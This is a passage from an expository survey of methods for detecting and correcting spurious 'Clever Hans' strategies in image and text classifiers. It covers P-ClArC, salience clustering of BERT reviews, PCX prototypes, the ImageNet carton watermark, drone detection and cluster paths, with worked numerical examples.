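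where $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is a reference point taken from pictures without the artefact. The first term deletes whatever $x$ has along $v$, and the second puts back the amount found in $z$. Every picture ends up with the same amount along $v$, so the later layers cannot use that direction to tell pictures apart.

P-ClArC can work without retraining because its formula becomes an extra layer in the network. Delzer and Bender point out that any later retraining should update only the layers after this added one. If the earlier layers can also change, the network may learn to represent the artefact in a new direction that the formula does not affect.

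P-ClArC assumes that the artefact's direction is at right angles to the directions of useful features. The toy network from earlier, with weights of 2, 0 and 3 for saddle, grass and tag, shows why it needs this assumption. If $v$ is (0, 0, 1), P-ClArC removes the tag and leaves the saddle activation unchanged. Suppose instead that all the pictures in the "tag" cluster also show saddles, with average activations of (4, 5, 3), while the comparison pictures show neither tags nor saddles and average (0, 5, 0). The direction from the comparison average to the cluster average is then (4, 0, 3), or (0.8, 0, 0.6) at length 1. With (0, 5, 0) as the reference in both cases, the horse scores are as follows.

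| Image | Original score | Tag direction removed | Mixed direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, recognised by the saddle | 8 | 8 | −2.88 |
| 3, recognised by the tag | 9 | 0 | 2.88 |

Removing the mixed direction ruins the good prediction for image 1 and still leaves the tag in image 3 with some influence. Even if the person who looked at the cluster named the tag correctly, the calculation uses only the list of images, not the name, so anything else those images have in common can end up in the direction.

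Anders and colleagues found this problem in real networks. Suppressing the collar direction in the face network also suppressed ears, which nobody had marked as an artefact. In the "stole" class, the direction for rounded corners was mixed up with a blue stole, so removing that direction would also remove some of the evidence for the garment. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports similar damage from P-ClArC, which significantly lowered accuracy on clean pictures. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) adds that suppressing a single direction may not be enough to remove the artefact.

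These cases also limit what we can prove about a cluster with ClArC. If accuracy changes after a repair, the network was using something along the direction, but it might have been the ears. Cutting out a tag leaves less doubt, because the person cutting can see exactly what was removed. If someone wrongly rejects a valid strategy, the repair removes a feature the network needs, even if the direction was estimated perfectly.

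### Ratings in film reviews

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) applied the same general approach to text in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*. They studied classifiers based on BERT, a language network that splits text into words or pieces of words, called tokens. For each token they computed an attribution score, which they call salience, by measuring how much a tiny change in the token's numerical representation would change the output. The scores are never negative, so a high score shows that a token mattered but not which label it favoured.

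Texts vary in length, and the third word of one review has nothing in particular to do with the third word of another. A grid like SpRAy's would make little sense here. Ebert and colleagues instead gave each text a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary,

$$r_j = \max_{i:\, t_i = v_j} s_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, $s_i$ is its score and $v_j$ is the $j$-th token in the vocabulary. If a word occurs several times, its highest score counts. They usually kept only the five largest entries, scaled the list to length 1 and grouped the lists with k-means. Two reviews that depend on the same word come out as similar even if it opens one and closes the other.

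They first tested this on a rule they had planted. In a set of film review sentences, certain pairs of made-up tokens determined the label, regardless of the rest of the sentence. The test set had 227 sentences with the pair for one label, and one of the three clusters contained all 227 and nothing else. SpRAy's horse clusters were never checked this way. The planted rule was easy to find, though, and clustering the network's last-layer activations also found it perfectly.

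The harder test used film reviews from IMDB. Ebert and colleagues sorted 2,500 reviews that the classifier had called negative into five clusters. In four clusters, the top tokens included words such as "terrible", "worst" and "boring". The top tokens of the fifth were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Those reviews contained ratings like "3 out of 10", so a classifier could predict the label from the rating alone.

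A search for such phrases found ratings in 245 of the 2,500 reviews. The table compares the best cluster from each kind of input. Precision is the share of the cluster's reviews that contain a rating, and recall is the share of the 245 reviews that the cluster captured.

| What was clustered | Precision, 5 clusters | Recall, 5 clusters | Precision, 20 clusters | Recall, 20 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
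| Attributions from gradient size | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Attributions from Integrated Gradients | 0.13 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Last-layer activations | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Word statistics without attributions | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

About 10% of the reviews have a rating, so a precision of 0.12 is hardly better than picking reviews at random. With five clusters, attributions from gradient size did much better than activations, and their result barely changed with 20. Clustering the activations produced a group made up mostly of reviews with ratings only when there were 20 clusters, and that group contained only a fifth of the reviews with ratings. This supports clustering attributions, but only if the attribution method is suitable. Clustering attributions from Integrated Gradients, an established method, did not produce the rating cluster with the same classifier and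 reviews.

The recall of 0.50 is harder to interpret than the precision. Most of the reviews with ratings that fell outside the cluster had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring tokens. The classifier may have used other words in those reviews, in which case excluding them was correct, or the scores may have missed a rating it did use. The phrase search can't distinguish between these explanations because it only shows whether a review contains a rating, not whether the classifier used it.

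### Testing a word by adding or masking it

The same study examined a classifier that labels comments by Wikipedia editors as toxic or not. Its accuracy was 93%, only slightly better than labelling every comment non-toxic, since only about 10% of the comments were toxic. A t-SNE plot of the attribution lists showed a dense group of non-toxic comments that all began with "redirect talk:". These comments were generated by software and made up more than 1% of the test set. They are harmless, but a classifier learns little from them about how people insult each other, and they make the test slightly easier. Ebert and colleagues infer that the classifier treats the phrase as a sign of a harmless comment, though they did not test this by editing the phrase.

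The ten words with the highest average attribution in toxic comments were mostly swear words and insults. Adding one of them at a random place in a non-toxic comment raised the predicted probability of toxicity by an average of 41 percentage points across 10,000 comments. Words chosen by how often they occurred with the toxic label raised it by 31 points, and identity terms such as "muslim" and "transgender" raised it by 6. Masking the ten words in toxic comments lowered the probability by 34 points, compared with 22 for the words chosen by label and 12 for the identity terms.

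These tests cover many more cases than the published edits of the horse photos, because software can insert a word thousands of times without damaging the rest of the text. They are good evidence that the attributions found words the classifier uses, but weaker evidence about the clusters, since the ten words came from an average over all toxic comments. They also don't prove that the strategy is bad. Adding "idiot" to a polite comment may well make it toxic, so the classifier could be right to change its answer. The fault is clearer in the harmless comment "dogs pee more than they poo", which the classifier labelled toxic, apparently because of one word.

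Words remove some of the guesswork in naming a cluster, because a list such as "10, 4, 3, /" doesn't raise the question of whether the network responded to an outline, a colour or a texture. But a word's meaning depends on its neighbours, and the lists discard word order. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, so the clustering can't distinguish them when those words receive the same scores. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that the method also misses strategies based on a text's length or a word's position. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) instead finds the attention heads (the parts of the network that pass information between tokens) that respond to telltale words, and traces each head's effect back to individual words.

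## Prototypes of concept use in ImageNet and bird classifiers

SpRAy clusters a fixed collection of heatmaps, so assigning a new picture to a cluster requires running the analysis again. Lapuschkin, who helped develop both SpRAy and PCX, lists this among SpRAy's drawbacks in *From Concepts to Prototypes* (2024), along with "fidgety parameters" and difficulty with large datasets. PCX avoids the rerun by building a description of each class once and comparing new predictions with it.

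Dreyer and colleagues applied PCX to three common image network architectures: VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. They used versions already trained on ImageNet and also trained their own on CUB-200, a set of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, and on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object.

### From relevances to a mixture of Gaussians

The analyst first picks an inner layer. All the copies of one feature detector in that layer form a channel, and PCX treats each channel as a concept. It runs LRP from the output for the class back to this layer, adds up each channel's relevance over all positions, and divides by the total size of the results:

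$$r_i = \sum_{u,v} R_{iuv}, \qquad \nu_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j |r_j|}.$$

Here $R_{iuv}$ is the relevance of channel $i$ at position $(u,v)$, and the list $\nu$ is the picture's *concept relevance vector*. The division turns the entries into shares, which can be negative. For example, the toy network's relevances (8, 0, 0) and (16, 0, 0) both become (1, 0, 0).

PCX then fits a *Gaussian mixture* to the vectors of all the training pictures in a class. A Gaussian in many dimensions is a cloud of points that is densest at its centre $\mu$. Its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each concept's relevance varies and which concepts tend to vary together. The mixture for class $k$ is a weighted sum of several clouds:

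$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, p_i^k(\nu), \qquad p_i^k(\nu) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (\nu-\mu_i^k)^{\top} (\Sigma_i^k)^{-1} (\nu-\mu_i^k)\big)}{(2\pi)^{n/2} \det(\Sigma_i^k)^{1/2}}.$$

The weights $\lambda_i^k$ add up to 1, and $n$ is the number of concepts. Each cloud is a strategy cluster, and its centre is the prototype. The analyst chooses the number of clouds. The software uses k-means to find the starting centres, then adjusts the centres, covariances and weights to fit the data.

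Three calculations compare a new prediction with the prototypes:

$$L^k(\nu) = \log p^k(\nu), \qquad \rho^*(\nu) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{k,i}\, \log p_i^k(\nu), \qquad \Delta_i^k(\nu) = \nu - \mu_i^k.$$

A low $L^k$ means that the prediction is unusual for its class. The most likely prototype is $\rho^*$. The formula for $\rho^*$ leaves out the weights, so how common a prototype is doesn't affect the choice. The difference vector $\Delta$ has a positive entry for each concept that the network used more than in the prototype and a negative entry for each concept it used less.

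Suppose the class "horse" has a rider prototype and a tag prototype, which differ in only two of the layer's concepts. The table shows each concept's mean share of relevance as a percentage, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Prototype | Saddle | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Rider | 40 (10) | 5 (5) |
| Tag | 10 (5) | 45 (10) |

A new picture has 30% of its relevance on the saddle and 15% on the tag. If the two concepts vary independently, the quadratic term $\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ is $(-10/10)^2 + (10/5)^2 = 5$ for the rider prototype and $(20/5)^2 + (-30/10)^2 = 25$ for the tag prototype. The log-likelihoods are −8.25 and −18.25, so PCX assigns the picture to the rider prototype. The difference from that prototype is (−10, 10), so the network used the saddle less and the tag more than is usual for the prototype.

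Both deviations are 10 points, but the tag adds four times as much to the total because its relevance normally varies less. The total also depends on the covariance between the concepts. If riders' pictures with less relevance on the saddle usually had more on the tag (a covariance of −30), this combination would be less surprising and the total would fall from 5 to 4.1. If the two relevances usually rose and fell together (a covariance of 30), the total would rise to 11.6.

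In one of Dreyer and colleagues' examples, a network correctly labels a flamingo, but the likelihood is slightly below the ordinary range. The closest prototype represents flamingos standing in water. In this prediction, the "water" concept has more relevance than in the prototype and the "red colour" concept has less, so a person knows what to check in the photo.

Estimating the covariance matrices takes a lot of data. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 channels, so each matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training pictures, which is roughly 160 per prototype if the class has eight prototypes. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when data are scarce, and Lapuschkin also lists small datasets as a weakness of PCX.

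### What the prototypes look like

PCX can compare whole classes by using a single prototype for each. In VGG-16, the prototypes for the brambling and the robin have a cosine similarity of 80%. Orange-brown patches are relevant to both, but a grey-white spotted texture matters more for the brambling. In the network trained on CUB-200, the lazuli bunting and the grey-crowned rosy-finch share a "brown colour" concept, while a "blue colour" concept matters only for the bunting. These colours and textures are reasonable features for telling birds apart.

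Using several prototypes per class reveals finer divisions within the class. EfficientNet's eight prototypes for "hen" separate brown, white and black hens, and VGG-16's prototypes for "ice bear" separate bears on ice from bears in water. When Dreyer and colleagues raised the number of prototypes for "fireboat" from one to four, boats spraying water separated from boats that were not.

Some clusters exposed labeling errors. The class "tiger cat", which should contain striped house cats, has a prototype made up of tiger images. "Lacewing", a kind of insect, includes Leopard Lacewing butterflies, and "passenger car", which means a railway carriage, includes cars and buses. These images were probably mislabeled because ImageNet's makers searched for images by keyword. A network that labels a tiger as a tiger cat is using features of the animal, as it was trained to do, so the error comes from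 the labels rather than from a spurious feature.

Other clusters do point to spurious features. One contains white wolves behind fences, with high relevance on "fence" concepts, and another contains dogs with tennis balls. For "Windsor tie" and "milk can", some prototypes depend on a "blur" concept because many of the training pictures have low resolution. One prototype for "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, shows soldiers whose heads were cropped out, and the network used the uniform instead.

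### Testing the prototypes

Dreyer and colleagues ran five tests on the ImageNet networks and averaged the results over several layers:

- *Faithfulness*: they switched off concepts in order of their relevance in the nearest prototype and measured how far the score for the class fell.
- *Stability*: they fitted five prototypes to different subsets of the data and measured how similar the prototypes were.
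- *Sparseness*: they measured how far each prototype was from a uniform list, in which every concept counts equally.
- *Coverage*: they fitted eight prototypes to pictures from eight related animal classes and measured how often a held-out picture went to the right one.
- *Outlier detection*: they measured how well the likelihood separated those eight classes from five others in the same animal family, on a scale where 50 is chance.

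The table gives the scores for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, in that order. Higher is better in every row. The ε-rule is LRP with a small constant in the denominator, and the composite version counts only positive contributions in the convolutional layers.

| Test | LRP, ε-rule | LRP, composite | Activations, maximum | Activations, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 | 12.6 / 13.6 / 7.5 | 11.9 / 12.5 / 6.3 | 11.1 / 13.1 / 5.9 |
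| Stability | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 98.1 / 99.0 / 99.0 | 99.3 / 99.2 / 99.1 | 98.7 / 98.8 / 92.8 |
| Sparseness | 37.1 / 36.6 / 37.0 | 21.0 / 22.8 / 14.0 | 7.1 / 4.9 / 9.8 | 11.4 / 12.2 / 24.0 |
| Coverage | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 42.3 / 56.5 / 50.2 | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 | 65.6 / 73.3 / 68.2 | 54.3 / 57.7 / 57.3 | 55.8 / 60.8 / 60.2 |

Dreyer and colleagues chose the ε-rule for the rest of their work because it did well on the other tests and its prototypes were still stable. The scores support using relevances, but they depend heavily on the attribution rule. Switching from one version of LRP to the other lowers EfficientNet's coverage by 21 points.

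### Why a stability of 99 can mean little

Maximum activations have the highest stability in the table for all three networks, but this is little evidence that the same strategies return. The score is a cosine similarity, which is high for any two lists in which most entries are positive and of similar size. For example, the invented prototypes (5, 4, 5, 4) and (4, 5, 4, 5) have a cosine similarity of 80/82, or 0.98, even though the first and third concepts are strongest in one and the second and fourth are strongest in the other. Two invented sparse prototypes that also swap their strongest concepts, (9, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 9, 0, 0), score only 18/82, or 0.22.

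Activation prototypes are dense in this way, with sparseness scores of 5 to 10. A rough calculation, which Dreyer and colleagues do not make, indicates how much similarity between prototypes could come from density alone. If two prototypes each have a cosine similarity of $c$ to the uniform list and nothing else in common, their similarity to each other is $c^2$. Assuming that sparseness is 100 minus $c$ in per cent, $c$ is about 0.93 for VGG-16's maximum activations and $c^2$ is 0.86. The same calculation gives a $c^2$ of 0.90 for ResNet-18 and 0.81 for EfficientNet, but about 0.40 for relevances from the ε-rule.

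So the relevances' 91.7 is probably better evidence than the activations' 99.3, because it is much further above what unrelated prototypes would score. How good 91.7 is remains hard to judge. Prototypes of the same class share many concepts, so even two different strategies for recognising a carton may be quite similar. The stability scores have no baseline for this similarity, such as the average similarity between different prototypes from the same fit.

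Averaging can also hide a failure in this test. The software pairs the five prototypes from one subset with the five from another to get the best overall match, then averages the similarities. An average of 0.917 could come from five prototypes that each returned with a similarity of 0.917, or from four that returned at 0.99 and one at only 0.63. The second case would matter much more if the fifth prototype was the one with a spurious feature.

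It is also unclear how much the subsets overlapped. Dreyer and colleagues describe them as "k-fold subsets", with ten folds, but don't say in the main text or appendix whether each fit used one fold or left one out. For a class of 1,300 pictures, using one fold would mean fitting five prototypes to 130 pictures, with no pictures shared between subsets. Leaving one out would mean fitting them to 1,170, and any two subsets would share 89% of their pictures, so high similarity would be expected. It would be impressive only if each fit used one fold. In his talk, Lapuschkin mentions only "random subsets of data", which fits either reading.

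In both cases, the test compares only the centres of the clusters, so it does not show whether the same pictures end up together. The subsets also come from the same trained network, so the test does not show whether a network trained from a different random starting point would use other strategies.

Stability falls as the number of prototypes rises, while sparseness, coverage and outlier detection improve. This trade-off complicates the search for Clever Hans strategies. A single prototype is close to the average of a whole class, so it should barely change from one sample to the next, but it cannot show a small group separately. Using more prototypes can reveal small groups, but each prototype is then based on fewer pictures.

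### Animal classes as stand-ins for strategies

Nobody has a list of the strategies that these networks use within each class, so for the coverage test Dreyer and colleagues treated related classes as if they were strategies. They took seven groups of animals, such as cats, snakes and terriers, and drew eight classes from each group seven times. They fitted the prototypes to half the training pictures and tested them on the other half. The prototypes assigned 56% to 71% of the test pictures to the right class, well above the 12.5% expected from random assignment. Activations also beat chance, but by much less.

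Classes are easier to separate than strategies, though. Training pushes a network to separate lions from tigers because they have different labels, but it doesn't push the network to separate two ways of recognising a carton. The test may also favour relevances, since the relevance vectors for lions and tigers would differ partly because LRP starts from a different output for each label. For two strategies within one class, LRP starts from the same output. Kage and Andreadis's experiment with the digits 1 and 8 is closer to the problem of separating strategies, because their network learned both digits under one label.

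The Gaussian mixture improves coverage only a little over plain k-means, which doesn't model covariances. K-means scores 55.7, 62.8 and 66.9 on the three networks, and the mixture scores 56.4, 66.5 and 71.3. In outlier detection, the mixture's advantage is also largest on EfficientNet, where it scores 82.8 against 77.6 for k-means. Most of the benefit over activations therefore comes from using relevances rather than from the more elaborate clustering.

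Only the faithfulness test intervenes on the network. Relevances from the ε-rule did better than maximum activations on all three networks, although the margin on VGG-16 was small (12.2 against 11.9). Adding prototypes did not significantly improve the overall score, but it did help when Dreyer and colleagues removed only the top 10% of concepts, which suggests that a closer prototype gives a better list of the concepts that matter most. This is some evidence that the finer clusters match differences in what the network does, but it does not confirm any particular cluster.

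### Cartons with watermarks

Anders and colleagues had already found a watermark in ImageNet's "carton" class, so the class can be used to test whether PCX recovers a known flaw. When Dreyer and colleagues summarised the class with a single prototype in VGG-16, the prototype's most characteristic concept was a grey "Chinese watermark" that covers the whole image. When they used eight prototypes, watermarked images appeared among the examples for two. The watermark is therefore part of how the network normally recognises cartons, and someone who checked only unusual predictions could miss it.

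Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested the watermark in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* by placing a transparent line of Chinese characters across every picture in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, fell from 76.1% to 49.4% across all classes, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The pictures it newly labelled as cartons included a goldfish and a pencil sharpener. The added characters mean "shortcut" and do not occur in the training watermarks, which name carton factories or people to contact there. The presence of such lettering therefore seems to matter more than its content.

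None of the carton pictures in the original validation set has the watermark. ResNet-50 got only 48% of them right, and Li and colleagues connect this low score with the missing watermark. Relying on the watermark thus hurts the network on the standard test, unlike relying on the horse photos' source tag, which also appeared in the test photos. PCX can also rate a carton photo without the watermark as atypical, because the photo lacks the prototype's most characteristic concept.

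*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) tested VGG-16, the architecture in which PCX found the watermark prototype, on cartons and four classes that the network tends to confuse with them, such as crates and envelopes. Adding watermarks to a quarter of the non-carton pictures lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The paper also introduces a method that splits a layer into four sets of directions, each with its own share of the relevance. One set responded to the watermark, and subtracting its excess relevance from the carton score recovered 3.6 percentage points of accuracy. That set also separated watermarked from clean cartons slightly better than the best SpRAy cluster (0.909 versus 0.842, where 0.5 is chance).

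A spurious feature may affect more than one class, although each prototype belongs to only one. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) added seven random characters to 998 pictures and measured how well each output of 20 ImageNet networks separated the marked pictures from the originals. Chinese characters strongly affected outputs such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have little to do with writing. Latin letters mostly affected outputs such as "web site" and "book jacket", where reacting to text makes sense. In GoogLeNet, another image network, as many as 285 of the 1,000 outputs were sensitive to Chinese watermarks. Some outputs across the networks consistently fell when a watermark was present.

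The feature can also matter more for some classes than for others. For the class "safe", *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports switching off the 20 most relevant channels that respond to the watermark in a version of VGG-16. These channels had helped the network, but it could still recognise safes without them. Other classes may use the same channels for valid purposes, so deleting them could do damage elsewhere, which is a reason to correct only the affected class.

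The concepts can also be hard to name. One channel that is relevant for cartons is most active for spider webs, judging by its example pictures. Dreyer and colleagues think it responds to thin lines, and so probably to the printing on a carton or to the watermark. Someone who saw only the example pictures might not understand why the channel is relevant for cartons. If they called it "watermark" and removed it, they might also remove the network's response to ordinary printing on a box.

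### Cats in cartons and other unusual predictions

Dreyer and colleagues found a cluster of training pictures, far from the main "carton" prototype, that show cats sitting in cartons. The network uses features of the cats to raise its score for "carton" and assigns these pictures a high probability of being cartons, but PCX rates the same predictions as unlikely for the class. When the number of prototypes rises to eight, these pictures get their own prototype, so whether they count as outliers or as a typical strategy depends on how many prototypes the analyst chooses.

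The watermark and the cats show why likelihood alone cannot determine whether a strategy is undesirable. The watermark is typical of the class but plainly invalid as a sign of a carton. The cats are unusual, but the label is correct because the pictures do contain cartons. Relying on the cats is still questionable, because the network might label a picture of a cat on a sofa as a carton even when no carton is present. Dreyer and colleagues did not test this by removing the cats or placing them elsewhere, so the evidence for this strategy is weaker than for the watermark.

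Their other examples include unusual predictions that were not obviously wrong. ResNet-18 correctly classified a bald eagle that hung as an exhibit in a room. The prediction had a low likelihood because concepts for the usual surroundings and the yellow beak were missing, but the feathers were as relevant as in the prototype. VGG-16 correctly classified an ostrich behind a fence. The outlier warning was more useful in this case because the fence itself had high relevance.

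A third example shows that the prototype itself can be wrong. ResNet-18 correctly labelled a sleeping cat as a "tiger cat", but PCX flagged the prediction as an outlier. The most similar prototype was the one made of mislabelled tigers. A jaguar-like concept was also more relevant than usual, so the network may have used the jaguar-patterned blanket under the cat as well. The difference vector shows which concepts deviate from the prototype, but a person still has to judge whether the deviation is acceptable.

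### Pictures from outside the training data

Dreyer and colleagues also used the likelihood to detect *out-of-distribution* pictures, which come from a different source than the training data, such as photos of rooms given to a bird classifier. They tested two versions of PCX, one that uses Gaussians and one that measures only the straight-line distance to the prototype, against three established methods. One of these uses the highest probability the network assigns to any label. Another, called Energy, combines all the output scores into one number. The third, the Mahalanobis method, measures how far a picture's activations lie from those of the training classes. The table gives average scores over the three networks and four outside datasets, where 50 is again chance.

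| Method | CUB-200 birds | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCX, Gaussian | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |
| PCX, distance only | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| Energy | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Highest probability | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |

PCX did best on birds, and Energy did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The bird result slightly overstates PCX's advantage, because most of its lead over Energy comes from EfficientNet. Energy averaged only 70.8 on that model, where it could not tell photos of rooms and buildings from birds, but it averaged 95.4 on VGG-16 and 96.0 on ResNet-18, within three points of PCX. PCX was more consistent, averaging 98.3 on VGG-16, 98.7 on ResNet-18 and 97.1 on EfficientNet.

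These results provide little evidence about strategy clusters, because Dreyer and colleagues used only one prototype per class. Covariances also cannot have contributed much on CUB-200, the bird dataset. It has about 30 training photos per species, far too few to estimate 131,328 covariance entries, and the version without covariances scored almost as well. The large lead over the Mahalanobis method, which uses activations from the same layer, also favours relevances.

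The task is also fairly easy, since bedrooms look very different from birds. When the unfamiliar pictures came from other species in the same animal family, as in the earlier outlier test, the Gaussian version scored between 71 and 83. PCX would therefore miss many unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data.

Dreyer and colleagues argue that PCX has an advantage over Energy even where it detects less, because a person can examine its mistakes. In one case, a blurry picture of a scene passed as an ordinary "Windsor tie" because its concept relevances were close to that class's prototype, with "blur" the most relevant concept in both. The missed detection traces back to the low-resolution training pictures. As with the watermark problem, the input looks typical because the network's typical strategy is bad.

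### Floods and cars seen from drones

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) extends PCX from classifiers that give a whole picture one label to a network that marks which pixels of a drone photo show floodwater and another that draws boxes around cars. The flood network, PIDNet, multiplies some of its signals by others that act as gates. Heydari and colleagues gave all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, reasoning that the signal that gets through already reflects the gate's effect. PCX then makes one concept relevance vector for each marked area or box, and the clustering works as before.

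With ten clusters, the flood prototypes included long, narrow floods, water across a wide plain, and small floods at street level. With four clusters, the car prototypes showed white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. Heydari and colleagues conclude that the detector developed four strategies for cars, but they had set the number of clusters to four. They also took the relevances from an early layer, in the network's stem. Early layers respond mainly to simple features, so the division by colour may reflect the choice of layer. Clustering relevances from a later layer might have grouped the cars by shape or viewing angle.

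The blurry cars make up 11% of the training examples, and their prototype has a cosine similarity of −0.98 to the average for all cars. Heydari and colleagues read this as a sign of poor data and suggest warning users when a new detection falls into the group. A value so close to −1 means that the prototype is almost the average list with its signs reversed, and blur does not obviously explain that. The detector may have given these cars negative scores. LRP starts from the output score, so a negative score could reverse the sign of every entry even if the detector used the same concepts as usual. The cluster would then show low confidence instead of a separate strategy, though a warning could still be useful.

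In another example, the detector mistook a window in a roof for a white car. The concept "white vehicle side windows" was much more relevant than in the nearest prototype, and PCX flagged the detection as an outlier. A rescue team could use this kind of help, but this is one chosen case, and Heydari and colleagues do not report how many false detections PCX catches or how many correct ones it flags. The detector makes many mistakes on which to test this, since it scored 0.571 out of 1 for cars on a measure that combines missed cars with false alarms.

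Their numerical tests evaluate the concept scores, not the clusters. On 100 validation samples, they removed concepts in order of relevance, then added them back, and measured the change in the output. Relevances from LRP's ε-rule and two gradient methods did well, while activations were only slightly better than a random order. The ImageNet results agree with this, although the task was different. They did not test whether the four car clusters or the ten flood clusters reappear when the data change, even though the detector had only 435 training images and PCX is weakest on small datasets.

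## A cat and dog classifier trained on coloured patches

PCX needs a backward pass for every picture and a choice of propagation rule. The method Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) propose in *Cluster Paths* needs neither, because it clusters only activations. They tested it on a network they had deliberately trained to rely on a spurious feature, so they knew what the clusters should reveal.

The method runs k-means separately on the activations at several layers. At each layer, a picture gets the number of its nearest cluster centre, and the sequence of numbers, such as 2→5→1, is its *cluster path*. Pictures with the same path form a strategy cluster, on the assumption that the network uses the same intermediate concepts to classify them.

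*PathFinder* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2022) had already traced a handwritten-digit classifier in this way. Four paths covered 97.3% of the zeros, and the average image on each path showed a different style of handwriting. The groups look sensible, but as with the horse clusters, nobody had a list of the real strategies to check them against.

### Red cats and blue dogs

Kroeger and Bindschaedler took the 32 × 32 pixel pictures of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 and put a coloured 8 × 8 pixel square at a random place in each. In 90% of the training pictures, the square was red for a cat and blue for a dog. A small network trained on these pictures reached about 95% accuracy (96.5% in the main comparison) on test pictures made the same way.

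They then clustered 10,000 training pictures at four layers, the last holding the network's two output scores. They used 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters respectively, which allows 24 paths through the layers. Three of these paths contained 9,997 of the pictures.

| Path | Pictures | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, a few others |
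| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed, 80–90 of each colour |

A path full of cats with red patches could reflect either the cats or the patches, so the exceptions are the most informative pictures. Based on the counts, the first two paths contain at least 86 pictures with the "wrong" colour, such as a cat with a blue patch, that were grouped with other pictures of that colour. At most three were grouped with other pictures of their animal. On the third path, where colour was no help, cats and dogs are mixed almost equally.

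At the first three layers, the pictures with mixed colours were grouped with the red ones, so two clusters per layer separated blue patches from everything else. The researchers used three clusters at the last layer because they had tried several numbers and kept seeing a third region. They would probably have missed this group if they had used only two.

### What happened when the colours became random

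In a second version of the test set, the colour of the patch had nothing to do with the animal. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%, close to guessing. The paths also stopped matching the labels, which the researchers measured by *weighted purity*:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\gamma} \max_j n_{\gamma j},$$

where $n_{\gamma j}$ is the number of pictures of class $j$ on path $\gamma$ and $n$ is the total number of pictures. For the three paths in the table, it is (4,526 + 4,531 + 431) / 9,997, or 0.95. On the test pictures, it fell from 0.96 with the usual colours to 0.54 with random ones.

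This control matters because a network that recognised animals and one that recognised patches could both score 96% on the normal test pictures. With random colours, the network could no longer tell cats from dogs, just as Hans could no longer answer correctly when he wore blinders. This is strong evidence that the network used the colour, but it comes from the drop in accuracy and would be just as strong without any clusters.

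The fall in purity adds little to the fall in accuracy. The last number in each path comes from the output scores, so pictures on the same path mostly get the same predicted label, and purity follows accuracy (0.96 and 96.5%, then 0.54 and 54%). Purity would also fall if someone blurred the pictures until a network that relied on the animals performed at chance. A mixed cluster can also leave purity almost unchanged. If the 847 pictures with mixed colours had joined the red ones at the last layer too, the purity of the table would have gone from 0.949 to 0.948.

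The experiment lacks a second network trained on patches whose colour didn't predict the label. A solid square covers a sixteenth of the picture and might dominate the activations even in a network that hadn't learned to use it, just as watermarks can stand out in the heatmaps of networks that don't rely on them. If the second network's paths also split by colour, the split would be poor evidence that a network relies on the patches. Kroeger and Bindschaedler did find that four gradient-based attribution methods agreed with the paths of the network they trained. In the published examples with red and blue patches, almost all the attribution falls inside the square.

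### Complexity, faithfulness and path agreement

The paper's other measures are easier to follow on its second network, which classifies the hair in celebrity photos from the CelebA dataset as bald, black, blond, brown or grey. *Complexity* is the number of possible paths, $\Omega = \prod_l K_l$, where $K_l$ is the number of clusters at layer $l$. With 5 clusters at each of four layers, it is 625. Only 131 of these paths occurred among 10,000 photos, and the 40 most common accounted for about 93% of the photos.

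*Decision-alignment faithfulness* is the share of inputs for which the path alone predicts the network's answer:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[g(\gamma(x_i)) = f(x_i)\big].$$

Here $f$ is the network, $\gamma(x_i)$ is the path of picture $x_i$, and $g$ is a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) trained to imitate the network. The score was 71% using only the output layer's five clusters, 78% using only the earlier layers, and 81% using the whole path. Raising the number of output clusters to 15 increased the score to about 90%, where it levelled off, but tripled the complexity to 1,875.

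The 78% is the most interesting of these results, because clusters of the output scores already contain a rough version of the answer. It would be easier to judge alongside the accuracy of always guessing the most common hair colour. The evidence for "faithfulness" is also weaker here than it was for PCX. Dreyer and colleagues switched concepts off and measured the effect on the output, whereas the random forest only tests whether paths and answers are correlated.

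*Path agreement* compares the path $P$ of a picture with the path $P'$ of an altered copy, across $L$ layers:

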